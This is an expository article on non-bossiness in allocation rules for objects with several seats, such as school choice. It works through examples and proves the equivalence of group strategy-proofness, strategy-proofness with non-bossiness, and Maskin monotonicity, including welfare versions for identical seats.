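# Non-bossiness in allocation rules for objects with capacities: what it requires and how it is tested

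## Allocation rules with capacities, and what non-bossiness demands

An allocation rule is a fixed procedure for deciding who gets what when money can't be used to decide. Pupils rank schools, students rank dormitory rooms, or employees rank offices, and the rule turns the rankings into an assignment. Economists compare these rules by checking which desirable properties each one has, and non-bossiness is one such property. A rule is non-bossy if nobody can change what others receive by changing the ranking she submits, unless what she receives also changes.

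Much of the theory concerns objects that only one person can receive, such as a particular house. But a school has many seats, so two pupils who both want it may both get in. Whether one pupil's ranking can affect another pupil's place then depends partly on the number of seats.

### The model

In *Local non-bossiness*, Duque-Rosas, Pereyra and Torres-Martínez (2024) use the standard model of school choice, which applies to any objects with several places. The model has a finite set of agents, numbered 1 to n, and a finite set of objects a, b, c and so on. Each object x has q(x) identical seats, where the capacity q(x) is at least one. Each agent receives at most one seat. An agent without a seat has the outside option, written ∅, which might be a private school, a rented flat or nothing. The outside option never runs out, so we can treat it as another object with n seats.

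Agent i has a ranking Rᵢ of all the objects and ∅, from best to worst and without ties. The expression x Pᵢ y means she ranks x above y, and x Rᵢ y means that either x Pᵢ y or x = y. An object she ranks below ∅ is unacceptable to her. She cares only about which object she gets, not about which of its seats she gets or who gets the others.

A profile R = (R₁, …, Rₙ) lists all the agents' reported rankings. R₋ᵢ is the same list without agent i's report, so (R′ᵢ, R₋ᵢ) is the profile that results when agent i alone switches from Rᵢ to R′ᵢ. An assignment gives each agent an object or ∅, and gives each object x to at most q(x) agents. A rule f picks one assignment f(R) for every profile R, and fᵢ(R) is what agent i gets.

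With three objects and the outside option, an agent has 4! = 24 possible rankings, and three agents together have 24³ = 13,824 possible profiles. A rule for them is in effect a table with 13,824 rows. The agents' rankings are the rule's only input. The capacities are fixed in advance, as are the priority orders in which schools rank applicants in school choice.

### Several seats per object, or several objects per agent

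In this literature, "multi-unit" can mean either that an object has several seats, of which each agent takes one, or that an agent takes several objects, each of which may exist only once. An object's capacity is the number of seats it has, and an agent quota is the number of objects one agent may receive. The two terms are easy to confuse because the school-choice literature often uses "quota" for a number of seats.

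Hosseini and Larson (2015), in *Strategyproof Quota Mechanisms for Multiple Assignment Problems*, study agent quotas. Each object has a single copy, and each agent may pick as many objects as her quota allows. The friends who share a season ticket in *Who Picks First?* (Chernulich and Yenmez, 2026) are in the same position, because every ticket is for a different game and each friend gets a bundle of tickets.

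Agent quotas, unlike capacities, make it necessary to consider how agents compare bundles. A ranking of single objects settles every choice for an agent who will receive one object, however many seats that object has, but it does not settle choices between bundles. Someone who ranks a, b, c, d in that order might prefer {a, d} to {b, c} or the reverse, and Chernulich and Yenmez leave such pairs unranked. Hosseini and Larson instead assume that agents compare bundles lexicographically, which means that an agent finds the best object that is in only one of the two bundles and prefers the bundle containing it. Papai (1996), in *Dominant Strategy Implementation on Private Goods Domains with Indivisibilities*, lets the value of an object depend on which other objects come with it.

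Incentives also differ between agent quotas and object capacities. When agents take turns and some pick more than once, an agent may do better by passing over her favourite object, if she expects it to still be there at her next turn, and taking a more contested one first. Chernulich and Yenmez show that this problem affects a large class of turn-taking rules. An agent who needs only one seat has one turn, so she cannot gain this way. A theorem about agent quotas therefore does not automatically hold for capacities, or vice versa. From here on, each agent receives at most one object, except where a source deals with quotas.

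### Efficiency and honest reporting

An assignment μ is Pareto efficient at R if no agent can do better without another doing worse. Formally, no assignment μ′ satisfies μ′ᵢ Rᵢ μᵢ for every agent i and μ′ⱼ Pⱼ μⱼ for some agent j. A rule is Pareto efficient if it picks a Pareto efficient assignment at every profile.

Preferences are private, and an agent can misreport them if that gets her something better. A rule is strategy-proof if it never does:

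fᵢ(R) Rᵢ fᵢ(R′ᵢ, R₋ᵢ) for every profile R, every agent i and every report R′ᵢ.

Here Rᵢ is the agent's true ranking and R′ᵢ is a false one. The condition must hold whatever the other agents report, so an agent under a strategy-proof rule does not need to guess their reports.

Group strategy-proofness extends this to joint lies. A group S can manipulate the rule at R if its members have reports R′ₛ such that fᵢ(R′ₛ, R₋ₛ) Rᵢ fᵢ(R) for every i in S, and fⱼ(R′ₛ, R₋ₛ) Pⱼ fⱼ(R) for at least one j in S. The rule is group strategy-proof if no group can manipulate it at any profile. Only one member has to gain, so the group can include agents whose own assignments don't change.

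### The definition of non-bossiness

A rule f is non-bossy if, for every profile R, every agent i and every report R′ᵢ,

fᵢ(R) = fᵢ(R′ᵢ, R₋ᵢ) implies f(R) = f(R′ᵢ, R₋ᵢ).

The left-hand side concerns one agent's assignment and the right-hand side everyone's. We can show that a rule is bossy by finding one profile and one changed report for which the left-hand equation holds and the right-hand one fails, but a proof that it is non-bossy has to cover every profile. Some economists write the condition in terms of how well off the agents are instead of what they receive, but the two versions are equivalent when preferences are strict, as Klaus (2026) notes in *On the difficulty of characterizing top trading cycles with identical houses*.

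Non-bossiness requires that an agent cannot change anyone else's assignment by changing her report unless her own assignment also changes. Unlike strategy-proofness, it does not limit how much she can gain by lying. It also allows her to affect others when her own assignment changes. For example, if she gives up a seat at a and moves to b, a rule can let someone else move into a and make a third person lose b without violating non-bossiness.

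Papai calls bossiness an indirect form of manipulation, which presupposes that one of the two reports is a lie. Thomson (2014), in *Non-bossiness*, points out that the definition works equally well if Rᵢ and R′ᵢ are both preferences the agent might sincerely hold. The definition then compares two situations that differ only in one agent's preferences, and neither need involve manipulation.

An efficient rule can be bossy only when there are at least three agents. With two, agent 1's assignment determines which seats are left, and efficiency requires that agent 2 get her favourite among them (or ∅, if she prefers that). So agent 1 cannot change agent 2's assignment while keeping her own. A rule that leaves desirable seats empty can be bossy even with two agents. For example, it might always place agent 1 at a, and place agent 2 at b or c, whichever agent 1 ranks higher.

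### Where the requirement comes from

Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein (1981) introduced non-bossiness in *Strategy-proof Allocation Mechanisms at Differentiable Points*, while studying strategy-proof ways of dividing goods. They illustrated it with a family of odd rules, which Thomson restates for three agents and a stock of divisible goods. Each rule uses an arbitrary split of agent 1's possible preferences into two non-empty sets. Agent 2 receives the entire stock if agent 1's reported preferences fall in the first set, and agent 3 receives it if they fall in the second.

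Nobody can profit from lying under this rule. Agent 1 gets nothing whatever she reports, and the reports of agents 2 and 3 do not affect the outcome. The division is also Pareto efficient as long as people always want more, because the others could gain only by taking from the winner's share. No agent is a dictator in the usual sense of always getting her best outcome. Strategy-proofness and efficiency therefore do not exclude this rule, which gives everything to one agent based on another's reported preferences, but non-bossiness does. Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein said they wanted to exclude such rules for simplicity of design.

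The boss in this example decides between the other two people but receives nothing herself. Because the model assumes that people care only about their own share, she has no stake in the decision.

According to Papai, the 1981 article put few restrictions on preferences beyond this kind of selfishness, but it did impose differentiability conditions on the rule, so that outcomes vary smoothly with reports. Seat assignments cannot meet such conditions because seats are indivisible. The definition of non-bossiness does not require differentiability, so it applies unchanged to indivisible objects.

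### An example with two seats

Suppose there are three agents, and object a has two seats while b and c have one each. Agent 1 chooses first. If she ranks b last among the three objects, agent 2 chooses next, followed by agent 3; otherwise agent 3 chooses before agent 2. On her turn, each agent takes her favourite among the objects with a free seat, or ∅ if she prefers it.

Suppose that all three agents rank a first, and that agents 2 and 3 both report a, b, c, ∅. Compare two reports by agent 1 that differ only in the order of b and c:

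| Agent 1's report | Order of choice | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Agent 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, c, b, ∅ | 1, 2, 3 | a | a | b |
| a, b, c, ∅ | 1, 3, 2 | a | b | a |

Agent 1 gets a seat at a in both rows, but the other seat at a goes to agent 2 in one row and to agent 3 in the other. The rows differ only in how agent 1 ranks two schools she will not attend, so the rule is bossy. Of the 24 rankings she could submit, six put a first. The other seat goes to agent 2 under three of those six and to agent 3 under the rest.

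The rule is nevertheless strategy-proof. Agent 1 picks while every seat is free, so an honest report gets her the object she likes best. The order in which agents 2 and 3 choose depends only on agent 1's report, and the seats left when each one's turn comes depend only on the agents who chose before her. Neither can therefore change which objects are available to her, and an honest report gets her the one she likes best among them.

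It is also Pareto efficient. Any reassignment that harms nobody must leave agent 1 where she is, since she already has her favourite. The next agent has her favourite among the remaining seats, so she must stay too, and then no available seat is better for the last agent than the one she has.

Rules of this kind are a common example. Feng and Coreno (2024), in *Breaking Ties among Equals*, give a version with one seat per object, in which agent 2 chooses before agent 3 exactly when agent 1 ranks a particular object second. They also give a version with an outside option, ∅, that is close to the 1981 rule. When agent 1 ranks ∅ first, she gets nothing, and the order of agents 2 and 3 depends on how she ranks a and b, two objects she finds unacceptable. If agents 2 and 3 both rank a first and b second, her ranking determines which of them gets a.

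Agent quotas create another way for a rule to be bossy. In Hosseini and Larson's example, agent 1 may take two objects and the other two agents one each. If agent 1 reports the ranking a, b, c, d, agent 2 chooses before agent 3. After any other report, agent 3 chooses before agent 2. Agent 1 can therefore swap a and b in her report and still receive {a, b}, while reversing the order in which the other two choose. An agent who receives only one object cannot do this, because she has no objects to reorder within her assignment.

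The fault in all these rules is that the order depends on a part of agent 1's ranking that does not affect what she gets. Suppose instead that agent 2 chooses next if agent 1 takes a, and agent 3 chooses next if she takes anything else. Agent 1 still determines the order, but every report that gets her a seat at a leads to the same order and the same outcome for everyone. This is a sequential dictatorship, in which agents choose one at a time and who chooses next may depend on what earlier agents took. It is non-bossy. A serial dictatorship is the special case in which the order is fixed from the start.

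If a has a third seat, the bossy rule gives everyone a at the profiles in the table, whichever of agents 2 and 3 chooses first, so agent 1's ranking of b and c no longer affects anyone's assignment.

The rule as a whole is still bossy, because non-bossiness has to hold at every profile. If agents 2 and 3 both rank b first, they compete for its single seat, and agent 1 can again decide who gets it while keeping her place at a. A second seat at b gives both of them a place. Object c needs three seats, because agent 1 may take one herself and still determine the order in which agents 2 and 3 choose, by reporting either c, a, b or c, b, a. Two seats are enough at b because agent 1 takes b only when she ranks it first, and agent 3 then always chooses before agent 2. The same rule is therefore non-bossy with three seats at a, two at b and three at c.

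## How non-bossiness relates to strategy-proofness

Neither non-bossiness nor strategy-proofness implies the other, although people sometimes call non-bossiness the weaker requirement. The rule in which agent 1's ranking of b and c sets the order of the other two agents is strategy-proof but bossy, and some non-bossy rules are very easy to manipulate. Non-bossiness is weaker than group strategy-proofness. When preferences are strict, a strategy-proof rule is group strategy-proof if and only if it is non-bossy.

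### A non-bossy rule that rewards lying

Suppose the agents take turns in the fixed order 1, 2, …, n, and each receives the object she ranks lowest among those with a free seat. There is no outside option, and there are enough seats for everyone. If a has two seats, b and c have one each, and three agents all report the ranking a, b, c, then agent 1 gets c, agent 2 gets b and agent 3 gets a.

This rule is non-bossy. Suppose agent i changes her report and still receives x. The agents before her keep their assignments, because the rule does not use her report until her turn. She still takes one seat at x, so the agents after her have the same seats to choose from. Their own reports have not changed, so their assignments don't change either.

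The rule is also manipulable. In the example, if everyone is honest, agent 1 gets c, her last choice, while a seat at a stays empty. She gets a if she reports c, b, a instead. Any agent who reverses her true ranking gets the free seat she likes best. This is her best report whatever the others do, because her report does not affect which seats are free when her turn comes. If all agents reverse their rankings, the outcome is the same as under a serial dictatorship with honest reports.

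The argument for non-bossiness does not depend on agents receiving their worst remaining object. It would also work if they received their best or second-best.

Voting provides many more examples. Pycia and Ünver (2022), in *Arrovian Efficiency and Auditability in Discrete Mechanism Design*, point out that every voting rule is non-bossy by definition. All voters get the same winner, so a voter who does not change her own outcome does not change anyone else's. Plurality voting, in which the candidate with the most first places wins, is therefore non-bossy, but voters can manipulate it. Suppose the favourites of voters 1, 2 and 3 are a₁, a₂ and a₃ respectively, and the lowest-numbered candidate wins a tie. If everyone votes truthfully, a₁ wins. If voter 2 prefers a₃ to a₁, she does better by putting a₃ first, since a₃ then wins by two votes to one. Plurality voting is also Pareto efficient,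 so efficiency and non-bossiness together do not prevent manipulation in voting.

Two rules that real school systems have used also show that neither property implies the other. Thomson observes that immediate acceptance, in which schools' acceptances are final at once, is non-bossy but not strategy-proof, and that deferred acceptance, in which they are provisional, is strategy-proof but bossy.

### Groups in which everyone gains

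Group strategy-proofness implies non-bossiness only because a manipulating group may include members who gain nothing. Weak group strategy-proofness requires only that no group can misreport so that every member gains. Thomson notes, citing Sönmez and Switzer, that this weaker property does not imply non-bossiness.

The rule in which agent 1 sets the order illustrates the difference. Agent 1 always gets her favourite object, so she can't belong to a group in which everyone gains. If her report stays the same, agents 2 and 3 can't both gain, because whichever of them chooses first gets her favourite of the objects still available. Nobody can gain by lying alone either, so the rule is weakly group strategy-proof, although it is bossy.

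The rule is not group strategy-proof in the full sense. In the earlier example with two seats at a, suppose agent 1's true ranking is a, c, b, ∅. If she reports a, b, c, ∅ instead, she keeps her seat at a, and the other seat there goes to agent 3 instead of agent 2. Agent 3 would get b if agent 1 reported truthfully. Agents 1 and 3 can therefore manipulate the rule together, since agent 3 gains and agent 1 loses nothing.

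### Maskin monotonicity

Maskin monotonicity links strategy-proofness, non-bossiness and group strategy-proofness, although its definition doesn't refer to misreporting or groups. Eric Maskin introduced the condition in his work on implementation in Nash equilibrium, where each agent chooses her strategy independently of the others.

Start with a profile R and the assignment f(R). Suppose the agents' rankings change to R′, but nothing that an agent ranked below her assigned object has moved above it. Formally, for every agent i and every object x,

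fᵢ(R) Rᵢ x implies fᵢ(R) R′ᵢ x.

A rule f is Maskin monotonic if f(R′) = f(R) for every two preference profiles R and R′ such that no agent ranks an object below her assignment under f(R) in R but above it in R′.

Suppose an agent reports a, b, c, ∅ and receives b. Her new ranking must keep b above c and ∅, but a can go anywhere. Eight of the 24 possible rankings qualify, including her original one. If she had received a, the six rankings with a first would qualify. A ranking that puts the object she already receives first always qualifies, because nothing is ranked above that object.

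Both rules discussed so far violate Maskin monotonicity. When agent 1 sets the order, she can switch from a, c, b, ∅ to a, b, c, ∅ and keep a, which is first in both rankings, yet the other agents' assignments may change. Under the worst-remaining-object rule, an agent 1 who reports a, b, c receives c. If she moves c to the top of her report, she receives b.

### The equivalence theorem

Suppose that each agent may report any strict ranking of the objects. Then the following three statements about a rule f are equivalent:

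- f is group strategy-proof.
- f is strategy-proof and non-bossy.
- f is Maskin monotonic.

Root and Ahn (2020), in *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms*, prove this for any constraint on which assignments are feasible, including capacities, so the theorem applies to objects with several seats. They credit Papai (2000) with showing that individual and group strategy-proofness coincide for non-bossy rules when each house has one occupant. They also credit Takamiya (2003) with the equivalence of group strategy-proofness and Maskin monotonicity for indivisible goods in general, and Alva (2017) with an independent proof of the whole theorem for a broad class of preference domains.

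The proof shows that strategy-proofness and non-bossiness together imply Maskin monotonicity, that Maskin monotonicity implies group strategy-proofness, and that group strategy-proofness implies both strategy-proofness and non-bossiness.

#### Step 1: strategy-proofness and non-bossiness give Maskin monotonicity

Let f be strategy-proof and non-bossy, and let R′ be a profile in which no object that an agent ranked below her assignment f_i(R) under R has moved above it. Let x be the object agent 1 receives at R, and let y be the object she receives when only her report changes, from R₁ to R′₁.

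If R₁ is her true ranking, she gets x by reporting it and would get y by reporting R′₁. Strategy-proofness means that she does not gain by misreporting, so x R₁ y. Nothing ranked below x in R₁ is ranked above x in R′₁, so x R′₁ y as well. If instead R′₁ is her true ranking, she gets y by reporting it and would get x by reporting R₁, so strategy-proofness gives y R′₁ x. Because R′₁ has no ties, x R′₁ y and y R′₁ x together imply x = y.

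Agent 1 therefore keeps her object. By non-bossiness, everyone else does too, so f(R′₁, R₋₁) = f(R). Next, we change agent 2's report from R₂ to R′₂. She still holds the object she held at R, and no object has moved above it in her ranking, so the same argument applies to her. After n such changes we reach R′, and the outcome is still f(R).

Non-bossiness lets us move from one agent to the next. Without it, agent 1's change might give agent 2 a different object, and R′₂ might lower that object in agent 2's ranking. We know only that R′₂ does not lower the object agent 2 had at R.

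Root and Ahn use menus to show that x = y. A strategy-proof rule in effect offers each agent a menu of objects that depends only on the other agents' reports, and gives her the object on it that she ranks highest. If x was agent 1's favourite on the menu and no object has moved above x in her ranking, x is still her favourite.

#### Step 2: Maskin monotonicity gives group strategy-proofness

Let f be Maskin monotonic, and suppose that a group S can manipulate it at R by reporting R′ₛ. Let μ = f(R) be the outcome under truthful reports and μ′ = f(R′ₛ, R₋ₛ) the outcome when S misreports. Every member i of S weakly prefers μ′ᵢ to μᵢ (that is, μ′ᵢ Rᵢ μᵢ), and at least one member's preference is strict.

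For each member i, let R″ᵢ be her true ranking Rᵢ with μ′ᵢ moved to the top and everything else left in the same order. We can work out the outcome of f at the profile (R″ₛ, R₋ₛ) in two ways.

We first compare (R″ₛ, R₋ₛ) with the profile of lies, (R′ₛ, R₋ₛ), where the outcome is μ′. Each member i of S now ranks μ′ᵢ first, so no object has moved above μ′ᵢ in i's ranking. The other agents' reports are the same at both profiles. By Maskin monotonicity, f(R″ₛ, R₋ₛ) = μ′.

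The profile (R″ₛ, R₋ₛ) differs from the honest profile R, where the outcome is μ, only in that each member i moves μ′ᵢ to the top of their ranking. If μ′ᵢ = μᵢ, this move only raises μᵢ. If the two differ, i already ranked μ′ᵢ above μᵢ, so the move puts nothing new above μᵢ. Since μᵢ does not fall relative to any other object in either case, f(R″ₛ, R₋ₛ) = μ.

It follows that μ = μ′. But then nobody in the group has gained, which contradicts the assumption that S can manipulate the rule.

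#### Step 3: group strategy-proofness gives strategy-proofness and non-bossiness

Group strategy-proofness implies strategy-proofness because a group can have one member. To show that it also implies non-bossiness, suppose that f is group strategy-proof but bossy. Then some agent i can switch from Rᵢ to R′ᵢ and keep her own object, while another agent j's object changes from x to y. Agent j's ranking Rⱼ does not change and has no ties, so she strictly prefers one of x and y to the other.

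If agent j prefers y to x, the pair {i, j} can manipulate the rule at R. Agent i reports R′ᵢ, which leaves her no worse off, and agent j reports truthfully and gets y instead of x.

If j prefers x, the pair can manipulate the rule when i's true ranking is R′ᵢ. Honest reports would give j object y, but if i reports Rᵢ instead, j gets x and i's assignment is again unchanged. In either case, the pair can gain by misreporting, so a group strategy-proof rule cannot be bossy.

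### What the theorem adds

In voting, every rule is non-bossy, so any strategy-proof rule is also group strategy-proof. When rules allocate seats, a strategy-proof rule may not be group strategy-proof, even if it is Pareto efficient. For example, the rule in which agent 1 sets the order is strategy-proof and Pareto efficient, but agents 1 and 3 can jointly manipulate it. With only two agents, every efficient rule is non-bossy, so a rule that is both efficient and strategy-proof is also group strategy-proof.

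Group strategy-proofness implies a limited kind of efficiency. Root and Ahn show that a group strategy-proof rule never picks an outcome if one it produces at another profile would make someone better off and nobody worse off. Otherwise, all the agents could jointly report that other profile. This comparison covers only outcomes the rule can produce, so a rule that ignores the reports and always makes the same assignment is group strategy-proof, even though it can leave everyone with her worst object.

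### Why individuals and pairs are enough

To show that a rule is group strategy-proof, it is enough to check groups of one or two agents. With ten agents, that means checking 55 groups instead of the 1,023 that the definition covers. According to Root and Ahn, Papai proved this result for houses and Alva for more general preferences.

The short proof in *Local Priority Mechanisms* (2023) uses non-bossiness. Step 3 above used only groups of one and two. So if no individual and no pair can manipulate a rule, the rule is strategy-proof and non-bossy, and by steps 1 and 2 no larger group can manipulate it either. Individuals must be checked separately from pairs because a pair manipulates a rule only if neither member loses, and an agent who gains by lying alone may harm her partner.

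In each pair in step 3, only one agent lies. So if a group can manipulate a rule, a single agent can manipulate it by lying alone, possibly at a different profile. She either gets something better for herself or, without becoming worse off, gets something better for one other agent.

Thomson doubts that large groups could often find a joint lie, agree on it and trust one another to carry it out, and he regards immunity to pairs as the natural requirement to study. With strict rankings of seats, the same rules satisfy immunity to pairs and immunity to groups of any size.

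### Where the equivalence fails

The proof that strategy-proofness and non-bossiness together imply group strategy-proofness assumes that agents are never indifferent between different assignments, and that each agent may report the ranking R″ᵢ, in which her new object has moved to the top. Thomson lists several models in which strategy-proof and non-bossy rules can fail to be group strategy-proof, so each must violate at least one of these assumptions. When he compiled the list in 2014, he wrote that no theorem yet identified the preference domains on which the implication holds. Alva's 2017 theorem covers many of these domains.

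Thomson's list includes exchange between owners of several objects and exchange of objects that come in types, where each agent owns and receives one object of each type. A small example shows what can go wrong. Agent 1 owns house h₁ and car c₁, and agent 2 owns h₂ and c₂. They swap houses if both report that they prefer the other's house, and likewise for cars. Suppose that preferences are separable, meaning that which house an agent prefers never depends on which car she has, and vice versa.

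Neither agent can gain by lying alone, because she can only accept or block each swap, and by reporting honestly she accepts the swaps she wants and blocks the others. The rule is also non-bossy, since agent 2 gets whatever agent 1 does not. But the two agents can sometimes gain by lying together. Suppose agent 1 prefers her own house and agent 2's car, and cares more about cars, while agent 2 prefers agent 1's house and her own car, and cares more about houses. If they report honestly, agent 1 blocks the house swap and agent 2 blocks the car swap, so neither swap happens. If both pretend to want both swaps, each gets a better object of the kind she cares more about and a worse one of the other kind, so both are better off.

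This rule is Maskin monotonic. *Efficiency in Multiple-Type Housing Markets* (2023) confirms that strategy-proofness and non-bossiness still imply Maskin monotonicity when preferences are separable. Step 2 fails, however. Agent 1's true ranking is h₁c₂, h₂c₂, h₁c₁, h₂c₁. To rank her new bundle h₂c₂ first, she must prefer h₂ to h₁, and separability then forces her to rank h₂c₁ above h₁c₁. But h₁c₁ is the bundle she receives when everyone reports truthfully. Because it has fallen below h₂c₁ in her ranking, Maskin monotonicity no longer applies.

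Thomson reports a result by Papai for agents who receive several objects from a common pool, with none owned in advance. If agents always prefer a bundle with more objects, strategy-proofness and non-bossiness together imply group strategy-proofness. So the implication does not fail merely because agents receive several objects.

With several divisible goods, a rule can also be strategy-proof and non-bossy without being group strategy-proof. Suppose each agent has an ideal amount of each good and likes amounts less the further they are from it. When the ideal amounts of a good add up to more than the supply, the uniform rule gives each agent her ideal amount or a common cap, whichever is smaller. This rule is group strategy-proof for one good, but applying it to several goods separately preserves only strategy-proofness and non-bossiness.

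For example, suppose there are 10 units of each of two goods, and two agents who would each ideally have all of both. The rule gives each agent 5 units of each good. Agent 1 cares mainly about the first good and agent 2 about the second. If agent 1 claims to want only 4 units of the second good, and agent 2 claims to want only 4 of the first, each gets 6 units of the good she cares about more and 4 of the other. As with the houses and cars, both agents gain from a trade across goods that a rule dealing with each good separately cannot make.

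Indifference can let a pair of agents manipulate a rule even when each agent receives a single object. Suppose a and b have one seat each, agent 1 chooses before agent 2, and the rule breaks ties alphabetically. Agent 1 is indifferent between a and b, so she gets a, and agent 2, who prefers a, gets b. If agent 1 instead reports that she prefers b, she gets b and is no worse off, while agent 2 gets a and is better off.

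Yet the rule is strategy-proof, because each agent gets one of the best objects still free at her turn. It is also non-bossy, because an agent who keeps the same object leaves the same seats for those after her. Step 1 fails because strategy-proofness implies only that when agent 1 changes her report, her new object is as good as her old one. Here her object changes, so non-bossiness places no restriction on what happens to agent 2.

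Thomson's example of indifference is exchange between agents who each own one object, where pairs of agents can manipulate some strategy-proof and non-bossy rules. Indifference also arises when a model treats a school's identical seats as separate objects, and Klaus shows that the equivalence fails for such identical objects too.

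## When objects have identical seats: what has to stay the same

Non-bossiness applies only when an agent's changed report leaves her own assignment the same. If an object has several seats, "the same assignment" could mean the same seat or the same object. Suppose school a has two identical seats, which the rule lists as a₁ and a₂. A pupil who moves from a₁ to a₂ has a different seat at the same school and is just as well off.

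"The same" can mean the same seat, the same object or the same welfare. These coincide when each object has one seat and preferences are strict. When objects have several seats, an agent can change seats and keep the same object. If agents rank the objects strictly, an agent who keeps the same object still keeps the same welfare, and vice versa, because seats at one object are equally good for an agent and seats at different objects never are.

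The definition in the first section compares the objects agents receive, because assignments there match agents to an object without distinguishing between its seats. Klaus models identical houses as separate items, so her definition of non-bossiness compares the individual houses agents receive. She calls the version that compares how well off agents are "welfare non-bossiness".

Five agents can fill three seats at school a and two at school b in 5! = 120 ways if we number the seats, but in only ten ways if we record just which school each agent attends. Each of those ten corresponds to 3! × 2! = 12 of the numbered assignments.

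### Welfare in the hypothesis, the conclusion or both

Non-bossiness requires that if an agent changes her reported preferences and keeps the same assignment, everyone else keeps theirs too. Thomson lists the versions that result from replacing "assignment" with "welfare" in the hypothesis, in the conclusion or in both.

If only the conclusion is stated in terms of welfare, the requirement is weaker than the original, because the other agents may receive something different if it is equally good for them. If only the hypothesis is stated in terms of welfare, the requirement is stronger, because it also applies when an agent's new report changes what she receives but not her welfare. Thomson notes that a rule that hands out a fixed stock in full can hardly ever meet the stronger requirement in such cases. For instance, if every seat is taken and agent 1 moves from a₁ to a₂, whoever held a₂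 has to move as well.

A hypothesis about welfare also has to specify which ranking measures it, since the agent has one ranking before the change and another after it. Thomson distinguishes versions whose hypothesis requires equal welfare under one of the two rankings from weaker versions whose hypothesis requires it under both. For identical seats, the choice of ranking makes no difference, because two seats at a are equally good under every ranking of the objects.

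The ranking used to compare welfare matters when an agent is indifferent between different objects. In the earlier example with alphabetical tie-breaking, agent 1 is indifferent between a and b but reports that she prefers b, so that agent 2 can have a. Her welfare is unchanged under her true ranking, but she is better off with b under her reported ranking. A version of non-bossiness that applies only when welfare is equal under both rankings therefore does not detect this manipulation.

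### Two rules that separate the versions

Suppose object a has two seats, a₁ and a₂, and object b has one. Each of three agents reports whether she prefers a or b, and there is no outside option.

Under rule A, agent 1 always gets a seat at a. If she reports that she prefers a, she gets a₁, and agent 2 chooses before agent 3 from the two remaining seats. If she reports that she prefers b, she gets a₂, and agent 3 chooses before agent 2.

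Rule A is strategy-proof. Agent 1 gets object a regardless of what she reports. Whichever of the other two chooses first gets the object she prefers, and the last agent's report has no effect.

The rule is also non-bossy if we compare seats. Agent 1 has only two possible reports, and switching between them always changes her seat, so the requirement never applies to her. It never applies to the agent who chooses next either, because that agent takes the free seat at a after one report and the seat at b after the other. The last agent's report doesn't change anyone's seat.

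Yet agents 1 and 3 can collude. Suppose all three agents prefer a. If they report honestly, agent 1 gets a₁, agent 2 gets a₂ and agent 3 gets b. If agent 1 instead claims to prefer b, she gets a₂, agent 3 gets a₁ and agent 2 gets b. Agent 3 gains a seat at a, and agent 1 still has one.

Comparing seats fails to detect this because agent 1's seat number always changes along with the order in which the others choose. Rule A is inefficient, since agent 1 goes to a even if she prefers b and the agent at b would gladly swap. But the problem does not depend on inefficiency. We can add seat numbers to a version of the efficient rule from the first section, in which a has two seats and b and c have one each:

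- Agent 1 chooses first. If she takes a, she gets a₁ if she ranks c above b, and a₂ otherwise.
- Agent 3 chooses next if agent 1 holds a₂. In all other cases agent 2 does.
- Agents 2 and 3 take the lowest-numbered free seat at the object they choose.

The order now depends only on agent 1's seat, so an agent who keeps her seat cannot change anyone else's. The rule is efficient, strategy-proof and, when each seat is treated as a separate object, non-bossy. But by swapping b and c in her report, agent 1 can still decide which of the others gets the other seat at a.

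Rule B has the opposite problem. Agent 1 always gets b. If she reports that she prefers a, agent 2 gets a₁ and agent 3 gets a₂. If she reports that she prefers b, agents 2 and 3 swap seats. The rule is bossy if we compare seats, because agent 1 can change the other two agents' seats while keeping b. But no report changes which school anyone attends, so nobody is harmed and no group can gain by lying.

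We can also add this reshuffling to an efficient rule, such as a serial dictatorship over a, b and c. When agent 1 takes b and the other two both take a, agent 1's ranking of a and c could determine who gets seat a₁. The rule is then bossy over individual seats, although each agent gets the same school as under the ordinary serial dictatorship.

The table applies the four combinations of hypothesis and conclusion to rules A and B. "Welfare" could replace "object" here because the agents rank a and b strictly.

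| If the agent who changes her report keeps her… | …then everyone else must keep their… | Rule A (two agents can collude) | Rule B (no group can gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| seat | seat | satisfies it | violates it |
| seat | object | satisfies it | satisfies it |
| object | seat | violates it | violates it |
| object | object | violates it | satisfies it |

Only the version that compares objects in both places rejects rule A and accepts rule B.

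### Group strategy-proofness goes with the welfare version

Klaus proves that when agents rank objects strictly and are indifferent between copies of the same object, a rule is group strategy-proof exactly when it is strategy-proof and welfare non-bossy. Group strategy-proofness does not imply the seat-by-seat version of non-bossiness, and that version combined with strategy-proofness does not imply group strategy-proofness.

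Her counterexamples involve three agents. Agents 1 and 2 each own a house of type a, and agent 3 owns one of type b. In the first, everyone keeps her own house, except that agents 1 and 2 exchange theirs whenever agent 3 reports that she prefers a. This is rule B with the agents renumbered.

The other counterexample shows the same thing as rule A but also respects ownership, so nobody who reports honestly gets a house she likes less than her own. Suppose agents 1 and 3 prefer type a and agent 2 prefers type b. If they report honestly, all three keep their houses, although agents 2 and 3 would both gain from a swap. If agent 1 claims to prefer b, she gets agent 2's house, agent 2 gets agent 3's, and agent 3 gets agent 1's. Agent 1 still has a house of type a, and the other two now have the type they prefer. The rule is strategy-proof, and it is non-bossy house by house because any agent whose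 report changes the outcome also changes which house she gets.

Step 3 of the earlier proof for strict preferences also works here and gives one direction of the equivalence.

For the other direction, Klaus supposes that a rule is strategy-proof and welfare non-bossy but that a group can still gain by lying together. She gives each member of the group a new ranking, with the object that member gets from the joint lie first, the one they get when the group reports honestly second (if it is different), and the other objects below in any order.

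Starting from the honest reports, the members switch to these new rankings one at a time. Each member keeps the object she got under the honest reports. If switching gave her the object she gets from the lie, she could gain by switching on her own. If it gave her anything else, an agent with the new ranking could gain by reporting the old one. Since she keeps her object, welfare non-bossiness implies that everyone else keeps theirs.

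Klaus then starts from the false reports and again switches the members one at a time. Each member already has the object that her new ranking puts first, so she keeps it by strategy-proofness, and again nobody else's object changes. Both sequences end at the same profile, so the honest and the false reports give everyone the same objects, and nobody gained from the lie.

At each switch, strategy-proofness implies only that the agent keeps her object. She may move from seat a₁ to seat a₂, and then seat-by-seat non-bossiness does not restrict what the other agents receive. The proof needs a version of non-bossiness that still applies after such a move.

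Klaus notes that Pycia and Ünver (2025), in *Ordinal Simplicity in Discrete Mechanism Design*, prove the corresponding equivalence for a broader class of models, also stating non-bossiness in terms of welfare. Their results cover models with constraints on which assignments are feasible and agents who may want one object or several.

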